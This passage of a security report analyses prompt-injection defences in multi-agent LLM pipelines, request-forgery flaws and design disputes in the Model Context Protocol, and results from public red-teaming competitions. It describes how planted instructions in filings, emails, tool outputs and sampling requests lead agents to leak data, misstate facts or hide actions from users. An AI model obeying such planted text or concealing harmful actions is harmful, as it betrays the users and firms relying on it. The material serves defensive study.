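| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Boundary checks gave the best protection against a poisoned document, cutting the success of tool-output attacks by 78%. But the success rate of attacks between agents stayed at 31%, even though the checks inspect every message between agents and the length limit should stop the route that relies on overlong output. The paper does not explain why the checks had no effect on these attacks.

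Scoped tool access stopped every observed attempt by an agent to use a tool outside its role. Overall attack success rates fell much less, probably because an agent can still misuse the tools it needs for its job.

Anomaly detection reduced attacks through the orchestrator by 84%. It runs alongside the pipeline without holding up messages, so a harmful action that takes only one step could finish before the detector raises an alarm.

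Signing takes 3 milliseconds per message and boundary checks take 12, which adds only 225 milliseconds to a 15-message job that would otherwise take 4.8 seconds. False alarms could be a bigger problem than the delay, because the boundary classifier has a false positive rate of 2.3%. If that rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, about 29% of 15-message jobs would have at least one harmless message flagged. Someone would have to review the flagged messages, or the pipeline would have to run without them.

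Paul and Nandy say the four defences together reduced the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Their own table gives about 3.2% when each category counts in proportion to its number of routes:

(3 × 3.8% + 4 × 4.6% + 4 × 1.2% + 3 × 3.4%) ÷ 14 = 3.2%

The same weighting reproduces the 31.2% for the undefended pipeline, so it is probably the intended one. The 4.2% equals the plain average of the direct and tool-output rates and may have been calculated that way. The paper says the remaining successes came from those two categories, although the table also shows successes in the other two.

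Some of the defended rates are also hard to reconcile with the number of attempts. Four routes with 50 attempts each make 200, and 1.2% of 200 is 2.4 successes. The paper does not explain how it calculated these rates. Both totals indicate a large reduction, but its exact size is uncertain.

### What a signature proves

Signed messages have the same limit as signed tool definitions. According to *Digital Signatures*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, a signature confirms who signed a text and that nobody has changed it since.

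Suppose a filing contains a hidden instruction to describe the company as free of debt. The retrieval agent follows it and writes a false summary. The pipeline's software signs the summary with the agent's genuine key, so the attacker doesn't need to forge a signature. The analysis agent checks the signature and correctly finds it valid, because the retrieval agent did write the summary and nobody altered it on the way. Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *MESA* that authentication between agents cannot determine whether a sender has been compromised.

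In a real example from software publishing, attackers compromised 84 package files belonging to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, in May 2026 and published them through the project's own release system. SLSA (2026), which sets standards for building software securely, explains that the attackers stole a genuine credential from the system's memory, so the malicious packages carried valid signed statements of origin. SLSA adds that the release system did not meet the isolation requirements of its Level 3 standard. Better isolation would have protected the credential, but the signatures could not show that it had been stolen.

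Paul and Nandy credit message signing with a 91% reduction in attacks between agents, from 31% to 2.8%. They argue that injected instructions cannot forge a valid signature. Signing defends well against an outsider who inserts a message under another agent's name. But they define one of the routes it supposedly blocks as starting with a compromised agent, and that agent's messages would carry valid signatures.

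The 2.8% average is also difficult to explain. The paper says that signing prevents three of the four routes between agents, but makes no such claim for the fourth, overlong output, which succeeded 28% of the time. If signing had stopped the other three completely and left this one unchanged, the average would have been 7%. To reach 2.8%, the success rate of overlong output must have fallen to 11.2% or less, even though a long message can carry a valid signature as easily as a short one.

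One possible explanation is that the test delivered many of the malicious messages without valid signatures. The 91% would then measure protection against impersonation. A firm should not expect the same protection against a poisoned filing. The table supports this, because signing left the rate for tool output at 43%.

The provenance record could offer more protection than the signature. If it showed that a summary came from an outside filing, the receiving agent's software could block that summary from triggering certain actions. The paper describes agents verifying signatures but not such a rule.

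A signed message can also be dangerous when its sender has not been deceived. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the orchestrator's request to a messaging agent included text retrieved from a database, which contained a planted instruction. The orchestrator never followed the instruction, and a signature on its request would have been valid and truthful. But the messaging agent took the instruction for part of the request and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. This happened even though each agent had its own CaMeL protection, which separates instructions from data.

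### A second pipeline with a stolen signing key

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what happens when the attacker holds the signing key. They also measured whether the attack led to a real action, so their experiment complements Paul and Nandy's.

Their pipeline had four components. The Supervisor, a fixed program without a language model, passed each task along. The Researcher retrieved and summarised documents, and the Validator approved or rejected the task. Both ran on the same Gemma 4 model. The Executor carried out the task on a sandboxed store of 1,000 email records. The experiment used 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and most tests were run three times.

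Two protections could stop the Executor from acting on a false approval. The first was a signed token, valid for one task and usable once. The second was a policy check, a separate program that looked up whether the rules allowed the proposed action on the data involved. It did not read documents or rely on the Validator's judgement.

In the first attack, the researchers replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals. The attacker also had the signing key, so the routine could produce valid tokens. The table shows the results for each combination of protections.

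| Protection at the Executor | Unsafe tasks carried out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Signed token only | 100% |
| Policy check only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

The compromised Validator approved every unsafe task in all four cases. The token did not stop this attacker, but the policy check blocked every unsafe action. Safin and colleagues conclude that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". They say tokens could still prevent attackers without the key from forging an approval or reusing an old one, but they did not test this. They compared the two protections in a single run.

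In the second attack, which resembled Paul and Nandy's poisoned-document attack, the Researcher retrieved a document that falsely claimed the task already had approval. No unsafe task went through, even without the token and the policy check, because the Validator treated the claim as suspicious. But for the same reason, it also blocked 59% of legitimate tasks without the two protections and 49% with them. The researchers attribute this difference to variation in the Validator's judgement, which neither protection could affect.

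An additional agent, the Observer, removed false claims of approval before the Validator read the summary. With the Observer, the share of legitimate tasks blocked fell from 49% to 7%. The Validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy check stopped them. A false claim of approval can therefore disrupt a firm's work without causing any unauthorised action. A filter too unreliable to be the only defence can still reduce that disruption.

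The poisoned document succeeded in 48% of Paul and Nandy's attempts and never in this experiment, but Paul and Nandy counted an agent stepping outside its role, while Safin and colleagues counted an unsafe action. The studies also used different models, and Safin and colleagues acknowledge that the false approval was conspicuous. A more plausible document might have deceived the Validator more often.

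The policy check's perfect score also depended on a very accurate policy. In the main tests, the policy was a copy of the correct answer for each task, so the result shows only that the software enforced the rules it had. The researchers then wrote a separate list of permitted actions and data without using the answers, and that list worked equally well. But they had also written the tasks, and their list agreed with the correct answer for all 60 tasks. A company with thousands of kinds of task would probably leave gaps in its policy.

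A policy that restricts agents' actions also cannot ensure that their statements are true. In the financial pipeline, it could block the code agent from the compliance database, but it could not prevent the output agent from misstating a company's debt, because writing about debt is part of that agent's job.

### Multiplying chances along a pipeline

Neither experiment measures the chance that a planted instruction travels through a whole pipeline. The following example uses invented figures to show how this chance depends on the number of agents and the number of entry points.

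For an instruction in a filing to reach the last agent, every agent before it has to pass the instruction on. If the chances of passing each handover are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of surviving all of them is their product:

P(survives every handover) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

With a 50% chance at each handover, an instruction survives three of them 12.5% of the time. Each additional agent lowers the figure.

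The number of entry points has the opposite effect. The financial pipeline can receive planted text through documents, outside services, database records and tool descriptions. If each entry point has a chance q of failing, the chance that at least one of n entry points fails is:

P(at least one fails) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| n | Instruction survives n handovers, at 50% each | At least one of n entry points fails, at 10% each |
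|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 19% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 34% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 57% |

An attacker can make up for the low odds of getting through a long pipeline by planting instructions in many documents. Suppose a planted instruction has a 40% chance of deceiving the first agent and a 50% chance of surviving each of three handovers. It then has a 5% chance of reaching the end. If the attacker can plant instructions in 20 filings, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

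### Why shared models break the calculation

Both formulas assume independence: the outcome at one point does not change the chances at another. If it does, the chance of passing the second handover must be calculated only for instructions that passed the first. Agents that run on the same model are likely to violate this assumption, because wording that deceives one will probably deceive the next.

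In an extreme case, half of all planted instructions always work on the model that all the agents use, and the other half never do. Then 50% of instructions would survive four handovers. Every instruction that got past the first agent would also get past the rest, so the three extra handovers would add no protection. Someone who tested each agent separately would measure a 50% chance at every handover and wrongly predict that 6.3% of instructions would survive all four.

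If the entry points share the same weaknesses, so that an instruction works at all of them or none, four entry points with a 10% chance of failure each give an attack a 10% chance of getting through, compared with 34% if they failed independently. The average risk is lower, but an attack that works at one entry point works at all of them. An attacker who can test wording on the same public model first would also send only instructions that work.

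*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two agents fail together on ordinary tasks. In 6,000 tasks where one agent handed its work to another running on the same model, the first failed 39.4% of the time and the second 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. In 90% of the tasks where at least one agent failed, both did.

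The first agent's mistakes may have caused some of this overlap by spoiling the second agent's input. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested agents that never saw each other's output, and they still failed together far more often than chance would predict. Using a different model for one agent weakened this correlation but did not remove it, and choosing that model from a different company made no consistent further difference. The study did not involve attacks, so it supports the argument about planted instructions only by analogy.

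Engineers knew of a similar problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected, because people with similar training make similar mistakes. It also cites a newer study of code by twelve language models, in which a majority vote among five models' programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent. The problem may get worse as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which more capable models made more similar mistakes.

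In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) tracked planted instructions through a two-agent pipeline. The first agent read a web page and saved a summary in shared memory, and the second read the summary and sent a report. Each instruction contained a unique code, so Wang could see how far it got.

| Model used for both agents | Runs | Instruction saved by the first agent | Instruction carried out by the second agent |
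|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 | 15% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 0% | 0% |

With GPT-5 mini, three of 20 instructions got past the first agent, and the second agent carried out all three. If the second agent had independently carried out only 15% of the instructions that reached it, the overall rate would have been about 2%. The sample is small, but the result matches the extreme case in which later agents add no protection.

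The order of the agents may also matter. Claude Haiku 4.5 never saved a planted instruction when it was the first agent. When GPT-4o mini came first and saved the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 carried it out in two of three runs, though three runs are far too few for a reliable rate. If larger tests confirm the pattern, a firm would gain more from putting its most resistant model where outside text enters than from using it to review the final result.

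### Combining checks and placing them well

The independence assumption also matters when a firm combines several defences. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks that decide whether an agent may carry out an action. Of 1,119 actions, 560 should have been blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of these. If their errors had been independent, they would both have missed 1.1% of these actions, but they both missed 5.2%. Pairing one judge with a fixed set of rules worked much better. The rules missed 13.4% by themselves, but the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence would predict.

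A second judge therefore added much less than its own accuracy suggested, while the rules caught many of the actions a judge missed. Yang did not test attackers who adapt to the checks. The rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a set of cases outside the areas they targeted, so they need updating as an agent takes on new kinds of work.

Paul and Nandy's results are mixed on this point. If their defences had worked independently, all four together would have let through 6.6% of attacks through tool output and 1.3% of attacks through the orchestrator. The paper reports 4.6% and 3.4%, respectively. The defences seem to have complemented each other against poisoned tool output but missed some of the same attacks on the orchestrator. This reading is tentative because some rates in the table are unexplained.

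A check also has to cover the attack's route. In one of Wang's tests, the planted instructions arrived in text extracted from PDFs, and a detector that examined the agents' outgoing requests did not reduce the attacks at all. A keyword filter on shared memory stopped every attack in the small PDF test but none in the comparable text tests against two models, so a good result on one route may not carry over to another.

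Li and colleagues studied which messages between agents most need checking. They replaced the messages on one channel at a time with plausible but false information, rather than planting instructions. In customer-service tasks, this led to a wrong decision about 35% of the time when the agents worked in a chain, and about 10% when every agent could communicate with every other. An agent in a chain often has no other source to check a message against. Across the channels, 20% accounted for 59% of the successful attacks. Placing detectors on the fifth of channels estimated to be most important prevented 32% of attacks.

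The retrieval agent's summary is probably one of those important messages, because the other agents may have no other information about the filing. The firm could let the analysis agent read the filing too, which would help it notice a false statement about debt. But the analysis agent would then read the planted instruction, and might well follow it if both agents ran on the same model. An ordinary program that looked up the debt in a second source would avoid this risk, but only for the figures someone had thought to check.

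## Request forgery in MCP servers, and the protocol's revisions

An MCP server can have the same coding flaws as any other web service. Li and Gao's scanner found these flaws far more often than suspicious tool descriptions. Agents make them easier to exploit, because an outsider who cannot contact a server directly may still be able to plant text that leads an agent to send the server a harmful request.

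### How request forgery works

In server-side request forgery, an outsider gets a server to send a request to an address the outsider cannot reach directly. A company's firewall blocks outsiders from internal systems but usually allows requests from the company's own servers. Some internal systems require no password because their designers assumed only colleagues could connect.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a supplier's web page, and the agent fetches it through an MCP server inside the company network. Hidden text on the page leads the agent to request a second address, in the internal personnel system. The server fetches that too, and personnel records enter the context window. The supplier still needs a way to get the records out, but a server that will contact any address can provide one. Some requests also do harm without returning data, for example by changing a setting.

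The risk is greater on cloud machines. Cloud providers commonly run a service at an internal address that gives programs on the machine temporary credentials for the customer's storage and databases. An MCP server that fetches this address for an outsider may expose those credentials. The damage depends on the server's place in the network and the machine's permissions, and the server's list of tools may not show either.

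A list of forbidden addresses is a weak defence, as Syed (2026) explains in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force. A domain name can point to a public machine when the server checks it and to an internal one when the server connects. A permitted page can also redirect the server to a forbidden address. Syed recommends that servers check the IP address when they connect and again after every redirect. He also recommends restricting outgoing traffic in the operating system or container, so that the limit holds even if the server's own check is faulty.

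These restrictions are awkward for a server meant to query internal systems. Its operator has to list the internal addresses the server may contact and update the list whenever an address changes.

### Five fixes reported in October 2026

Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reported that five organisations had fixed request-forgery flaws in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, had reported the flaws in all five cases.

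Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases did not check which IP addresses it connected to and did not restrict redirects, so a crafted value in a tool call could make the server send requests to internal systems. Google's advisory rates the severity of the flaw, CVE-2026-14540, at 8.0 out of 10. The fix added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges, and a guard against domain names that resolve to a different address after the check.

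JPMorgan's documentation search server had two tools for fetching content. One accepted only approved domains, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that did not have this flaw, because it never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. Weaviate restricted the endpoint settings of its Google module to Google's own hosts. DINUM's server, which gives agents access to France's open-data platform, had fetched addresses supplied from outside.

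Google's advisory independently confirms the Google case, but the details about JPMorgan, Weaviate and DINUM come from Syed. He also says five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have open findings.

In May, Syed had called the problem structural and predicted that teams that shared no code would make the same mistake. The five fixes fit that prediction, but they are weak evidence that MCP is the cause. Syed was looking for this flaw, so the cases don't show how common it is, and web applications were vulnerable to request forgery long before MCP. With MCP, however, a language model supplies the address, possibly from a stranger's text, and a developer who sees the agent as an authorised caller may not think to check it.

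The MCP project's own advice would have done little to prevent Google's and JPMorgan's flaws, which concerned addresses in tool calls. Its *Security Best Practices* discusses request forgery at length, but mainly for the addresses that a client fetches while obtaining authorisation from a server. Developers can also ignore advice that does apply. CraftedSignal, a vulnerability feed, lists a flaw in the mcp-security framework, which fetched untrusted addresses during authorisation without the recommended checks.

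### CVE-2025-49596 and the dispute over local servers

A host can run an MCP server on the user's own computer and exchange messages with it over stdio, the server's standard input and output. The host starts the server by running a command from its settings, so anyone who can change that command can run a program of their choice with the host's permissions.

MCP Inspector, the project's tool for testing servers, had a serious flaw, CVE-2025-49596. The Inspector includes a helper program that starts local servers on request. Before version 0.14.1, the helper did not check who had sent the request, so a malicious web page open in a developer's browser could run commands on the developer's computer. The maintainers fixed this by adding authentication, without changing the protocol.

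In April 2026, the security firm OX Security argued that MCP's design was at fault. The firm's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes how the official MCP software kits run any command an application gives them, even one that does not start an MCP server. According to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the kit returns an error in that case, but only after running the command.

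OX found several ways for outsiders to supply the command. Some AI applications accepted it through a web page, sometimes without a login. In the code editor Windsurf, a planted instruction could trigger a command without any action by the user. OX also ran commands on six live platforms and got a harmless test entry into nine of 11 MCP registries.

The headline figures are less informative because the 150 million downloads include many installations that never take a command from an outsider, and 200,000 is OX's upper estimate of vulnerable servers. OX lists ten affected products, two of which share a vulnerability number, and marked three as patched when it published.

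Anthropic declined to change the design and called the behaviour "expected", as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* also reported. According to OX, Anthropic considers the stdio design a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking the input. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* takes a similar position. It argues that a malicious local server can already run any code once the user starts it, and warns that the stdio connection "is not a sandbox".

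Anthropic's reply is convincing when a developer types a command into their own settings, because the connection exists to run that command. It is less convincing when a web application builds the command from a stranger's input, which is how most of the products on OX's list were vulnerable. The developers of those products made the mistake, but so many projects misuse the same function that its designers have reason to make the misuse harder.

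OX proposed that the official kits accept only approved commands, or only servers described in a manifest, a file that lists in advance what may run. OX itself found a weakness in the first idea when it bypassed the list of approved commands in one product, Upsonic, by using the options of a permitted program. A manifest would be stricter, but developers would need a way around it to test their own servers, and some would probably leave that workaround in the finished product. OX sells software that detects these configurations, so it benefits from attention to the problem, though that does not affect the vulnerabilities it demonstrated.

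A sandbox would limit the damage from a flaw, no matter who is responsible for it. The project's guidance recommends one for local servers, with access only to the files and network connections they need. It also requires hosts that offer one-click installation to show the full command and ask for approval before running it. Many users would not understand the command, so the sandbox is the more dependable protection, though it makes extra work for the user, who has to grant access to each folder the server needs.

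### What each revision changed

MCP's versions carry dates instead of numbers. Anthropic counts the version of 28 July 2026 as the fifth.

| Version | Authorisation | Sessions and requests from servers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No common framework | Servers can ask the host's model for text, a feature called sampling |
| 26 March 2025 | A framework that uses OAuth | A new way to connect to remote servers, with optional session identifiers |
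| 18 June 2025 | Tokens tied to one server; guidance on consent | Servers can ask the user for information during a task, a feature called elicitation |
| 25 November 2025 | Hosts can request further permissions when a task needs them | Sampling requests can include tools |
| 28 July 2026 | Stricter checks on who issued a login code or credential | No sessions; servers can make requests only while handling a client's request |

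The June 2025 rule on tokens forbids a server from accepting a token meant for another service and passing it on. Without the rule, an attacker could use a stolen token in more places, and the other service's logs might not show who had made the request.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025), published with that version, also addressed servers that connect many MCP clients to one outside service. Such a server can become another confused deputy, even with no language model involved. It may identify itself to the service in the same way for every client, so if the user has approved one client, the service may skip its consent screen for another, including one that an attacker has registered. The guidance therefore requires the MCP server to ask the user separately about each client.

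In November 2025, the Model Context Protocol added support for requesting permissions in stages. An agent can start with permission to read and ask for permission to write only when a task requires it. Until the user approves that request, a planted instruction cannot make the agent write anything. The user has to answer more prompts, though, and after the user grants write permission, a planted instruction can make the agent write too.

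MCP's token rule is a normative security requirement, meaning a rule that compliant software must follow, so the claim in Syed's June 2026 draft that MCP has none is too strong. But the protocol's rules are much more detailed for authorisation than for what a server does with the contents of a tool call.

The July revision extended the authorisation rules. A host often connects to many servers, which may use different authorisation servers to issue credentials. A malicious authorisation server could try to mislead the host about who had issued a login code, so that the host sent the code to the attacker. The announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026) says that checking the issuer's name prevents this attack. However, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires hosts to check the name only if it is present, and recommends but does not require that authorisation servers include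 it. The project plans to have hosts reject responses without the name in a future version.

Another change improves authorisation but creates a new opportunity for request forgery. Clients used to register with each authorisation server. The project now prefers that a client publish a description of itself at a web address for the authorisation server to fetch. An unknown client therefore chooses an address for the server to visit, which Model Context Protocol warns could be a private administration page. The final specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) advises authorisation servers to consider this risk.

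The July revision closes another route for request forgery. A tool's description of its input format can refer to a definition stored at another address. According to the Model Context Protocol's release candidate notes, software must not fetch these definitions automatically, so a malicious server can't use one to send a compliant host to an internal address.

### Sessions and the handles that replaced them

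In the earlier versions, a remote server could give each client a session identifier, which the client sent with every later request. If a server treated this identifier as proof of identity, anyone who obtained it could act as the user. On some servers, an attacker with the identifier could also insert messages that the real client would later receive as genuine. The guidance already prohibited using sessions for authentication, but developers could ignore it.

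The July revision removed sessions from the protocol. Each request now contains the information the server needs to process it, so any copy of the server can answer. The change was mainly meant to make large services easier to run, but it also means attackers have no protocol session to steal.

Many servers still have to keep information between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket. They can now give the model a handle, a short identifier that the model includes in later calls. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that handles create a new danger because, unlike session identifiers, which travelled outside the conversation, they are in the context window, where a planted instruction could lead the agent to reveal or replace them.

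If a server accepts a handle from anyone who presents it, an attacker can use a stolen one. The server can prevent this by checking that the handle belongs to the user named in the access token. Even then, a planted instruction could make the user's own agent act on the wrong basket. The old rule against trusting session identifiers also applies to handles, and developers again have to follow it themselves.

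The revision also requires remote requests to name the tool in a header, a label outside the main message. A company's gateway can then block a dangerous tool without reading the whole message. An attacker might name a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the message, so servers must reject requests where the two names differ. If a server skips this check, the attacker could use a tool that the gateway is meant to block.

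### Removed or only deprecated

SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (June 2026) reported that the upcoming version would remove server-initiated prompts and make OAuth 2.1 mandatory. The final specification is more complicated than that summary.

| Feature | Status since 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Opening handshake and protocol sessions | Removed |
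| Separate messages in which a server asks the client for something | Replaced; the server puts its question in its reply to the client's request |
| Sampling | Deprecated, but still works |
| Roots, by which a host tells a server which folders to use | Deprecated, but still works |
| Logging through the protocol | Deprecated, but still works |
| Automatic registration of clients | Deprecated, but still available for older authorisation servers |

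Deprecation means that developers should not add a feature to new software and should prepare for its removal. The project promises at least twelve months' notice, so it cannot remove sampling before late July 2027. Removal will also require a separate decision. Until sampling is removed, a server can still request text from the host's model if the host supports the feature.

A server can now send a request to the client only while handling a request from that client, which earlier versions of the protocol recommended but did not require. A compliant host would therefore reject a sampling request from a server that the agent had never called. A malicious server can still send one when the agent calls one of its tools.

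The revision also doesn't ensure that every server requires a login. The project's guidance sets rules for servers "that implement authorization", which allows for servers that don't. Kale notes that the protocol requires no authentication by default and cites a scan by the firm Censys that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in late April.

### Three weaknesses in the first version

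In January 2026, Narek Maloyan and Dmitry Namiot published *Breaking the Protocol*, an analysis of the protocol's design. They examined the first version and identified three weaknesses, although three newer versions had already appeared.

Servers declare their own capabilities, and hosts cannot independently verify them. A server that declares it only supplies data can later send a sampling request, and the specification did not require hosts to reject it.

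Sampling also lets a server label its request as coming from the user, and the model then receives it in the same form as a real instruction from the user. The researchers examined Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue and found that none showed users any difference between the two.

The third weakness is the shared context window, in which text from one server can lead the model to use another server. Maloyan and Namiot accept that MCP's designers chose this so that tools could work together, but object that users have no say in it.

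The researchers tested 847 attack scenarios with five servers and three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. For comparison, they connected the same tools to the models without MCP. They then added AttestMCP, their proposed extension to MCP. It gives each server a signed certificate of its capabilities, authenticates every message and labels sampling requests with their origin. It also requires the user's approval before data passes between servers.

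| Attack | Without MCP | With MCP | With MCP and AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved data | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| From one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

According to the paper's summary, MCP increases attack success by "23–41%". These are differences in percentage points, and the range omits the smallest, 16.6 points for instructions in retrieved data. It is also unclear why MCP would make that attack more successful, since a model receives only the text in its context window and the researchers used the same planted text and equivalent tools in both set-ups. The host may have presented the text differently, in which case the result would reflect that host more than the protocol.

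AttestMCP may also reduce task completion more than the paper suggests. In a separate test, asking the user to approve each transfer between servers reduced successful attacks from 61.3% to 31.7%, and the agents completed 87.4% of their ordinary tasks, down from 94.2%. Forbidding all transfers reduced successful attacks to 8.7% but task completion to 61.8%. AttestMCP supposedly asks the user by default, yet these attacks also succeed against it 8.7% of the time. If the researchers tested it with transfers forbidden, agents with that level of protection would fail at more than a third of the tasks they would otherwise complete.

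The results also favour the extension because the researchers assumed that users read every approval prompt carefully, and because they did not test attackers who adapt to AttestMCP. Certificates cannot stop an approved server from returning malicious content, and they would do little at first because hosts would have to accept many older servers without them.

The July revision deprecates sampling and limits when servers can use it. It also deprecates an option that let a server ask the host to add context from all connected servers to a sampling request. But the list of changes includes no requirement to label text that comes from a server, so servers can still disguise their text wherever hosts support sampling.

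The other two weaknesses remain. Servers still describe their own identity and capabilities, and nobody certifies the descriptions. Text from different servers can also appear together in one context window. Handles may increase this mixing, since the project encourages models to pass them between tools.

### How much a protocol can enforce

The request-forgery cases are the strongest evidence for leaving security to developers. The protocol carries an address from the agent to the server, but it provides no way to check which machine the server then contacts, so Google and JPMorgan had to correct their own code. The host likewise controls what enters the context window, so a protocol rule on separating servers would have no effect in a host that did not implement it.

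Besides describing messages, the MCP project publishes software kits that many developers build on, so a kit's defaults affect all of their products. The NSA criticised MCP's design as flexible and underspecified. The removal of sessions shows how a change to the shared design can help developers, who no longer have to remember a rule about session identifiers.

The value of a safer default depends on how many legitimate uses it would block. Refusing to fetch outside definitions automatically causes developers little inconvenience. Refusing to run unlisted local commands would interrupt ordinary development, so Anthropic's objection has some merit, although a kit could require developers to turn that ability on explicitly. Separating all servers would defeat much of MCP's purpose, as the fall in completed tasks in Maloyan and Namiot's test suggests.

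Since the July revision, a proposed change to the MCP standard cannot become final until the project's compliance tests include a scenario for it. The project also uses these tests to rate its official software development kits. The tests could check that a kit rejects a mismatched header, but a company that writes its own tool for fetching web pages still has to test that tool for request forgery.

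## How often injected instructions succeed against current models

The risk also depends on how often models follow planted instructions, which a protocol cannot control. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that between 0% and 57% of injection attempts succeeded in tests of one recent model, Claude Fable 5.1. The rate depended on the task, the attacker's preparation and the safeguards in use.

### From fixed tests to public competitions

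AgentDojo, published in 2024, tested indirect prompt injection against agents that call tools. According to a comparison in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), it did not cover coding agents or agents that operate a computer through its screen. It also had no regular updates, and a fixed set of attacks becomes outdated quickly because developers improve their models against known attacks while attackers look for new ones. OpenAI said in *GPT-Red* (July 2026) that its latest models had already saturated commonly used robustness tests, meaning they scored too well for the tests to reveal much.

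Much of this testing now happens in public red-teaming competitions, where participants try to break a system with its owner's permission, because they keep producing new attacks. In a 2025 competition, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. When researchers reran a selection of the attacks, most models broke the rules in nearly every scenario within ten tries, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Indirect attacks aimed at extracting confidential information succeeded 29.8% of the time, compared with 7.8% for direct ones.

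### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The security firm Gray Swan ran the next large competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several AI companies advised on it. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models from 2025, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

Each of the 41 scenarios began partway through an ordinary task. In one, a user asked an agent to check for urgent emails, and the participant controlled the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The participant tried to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Other scenarios involved reviewing code or approving requests in a web interface.

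In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its answer gave the user no sign of it. Dziemian and colleagues added the second condition because users tend to read an agent's answer rather than the long record of its tool calls.

The participants had several advantages over a real attacker. They could read the whole conversation, knew which action they had to trigger, and could test an attack repeatedly before submitting it. The organisers also asked the AI companies to switch off their filters. But participants could plant text in only one place and could not build up an attack over several exchanges.

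| Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

The attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 looks very low, but participants still found at least one successful attack against it in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios. They did so against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The concealment rule also makes the models look safer than they were, because it excludes harmful actions that the agent mentioned, which still do damage. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, only about a quarter of the harmful actions also passed the concealment test, so it probably carried out the action in about 2% of attempts.

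Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, which is a reason for some caution. But Gray Swan ran the contest and gave each participant randomised names for the models, so nobody could deliberately spare one company's models. Dziemian and colleagues also found no clear link between the success rate of attacks on a model and the number of people who attacked it. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on them succeeded at very different rates.

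The researchers later ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A firm that tests its agents only with attacks developed on a weak model may therefore overestimate the agents' resistance. In pipelines that mix models, an attack that works on the best model will often work on the rest.

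Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In October the company relaunched its contest platform with $300,000 in prizes for attacks on AI agents (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

### The newest published rates

Gray Swan turns the competition attacks into a benchmark. For the version in the system card of Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic's report on its tests of the model), Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models. The attacks were fixed, so the attacker could not adapt. The table shows the chance that at least one attack succeeded within the given number of attempts.

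| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

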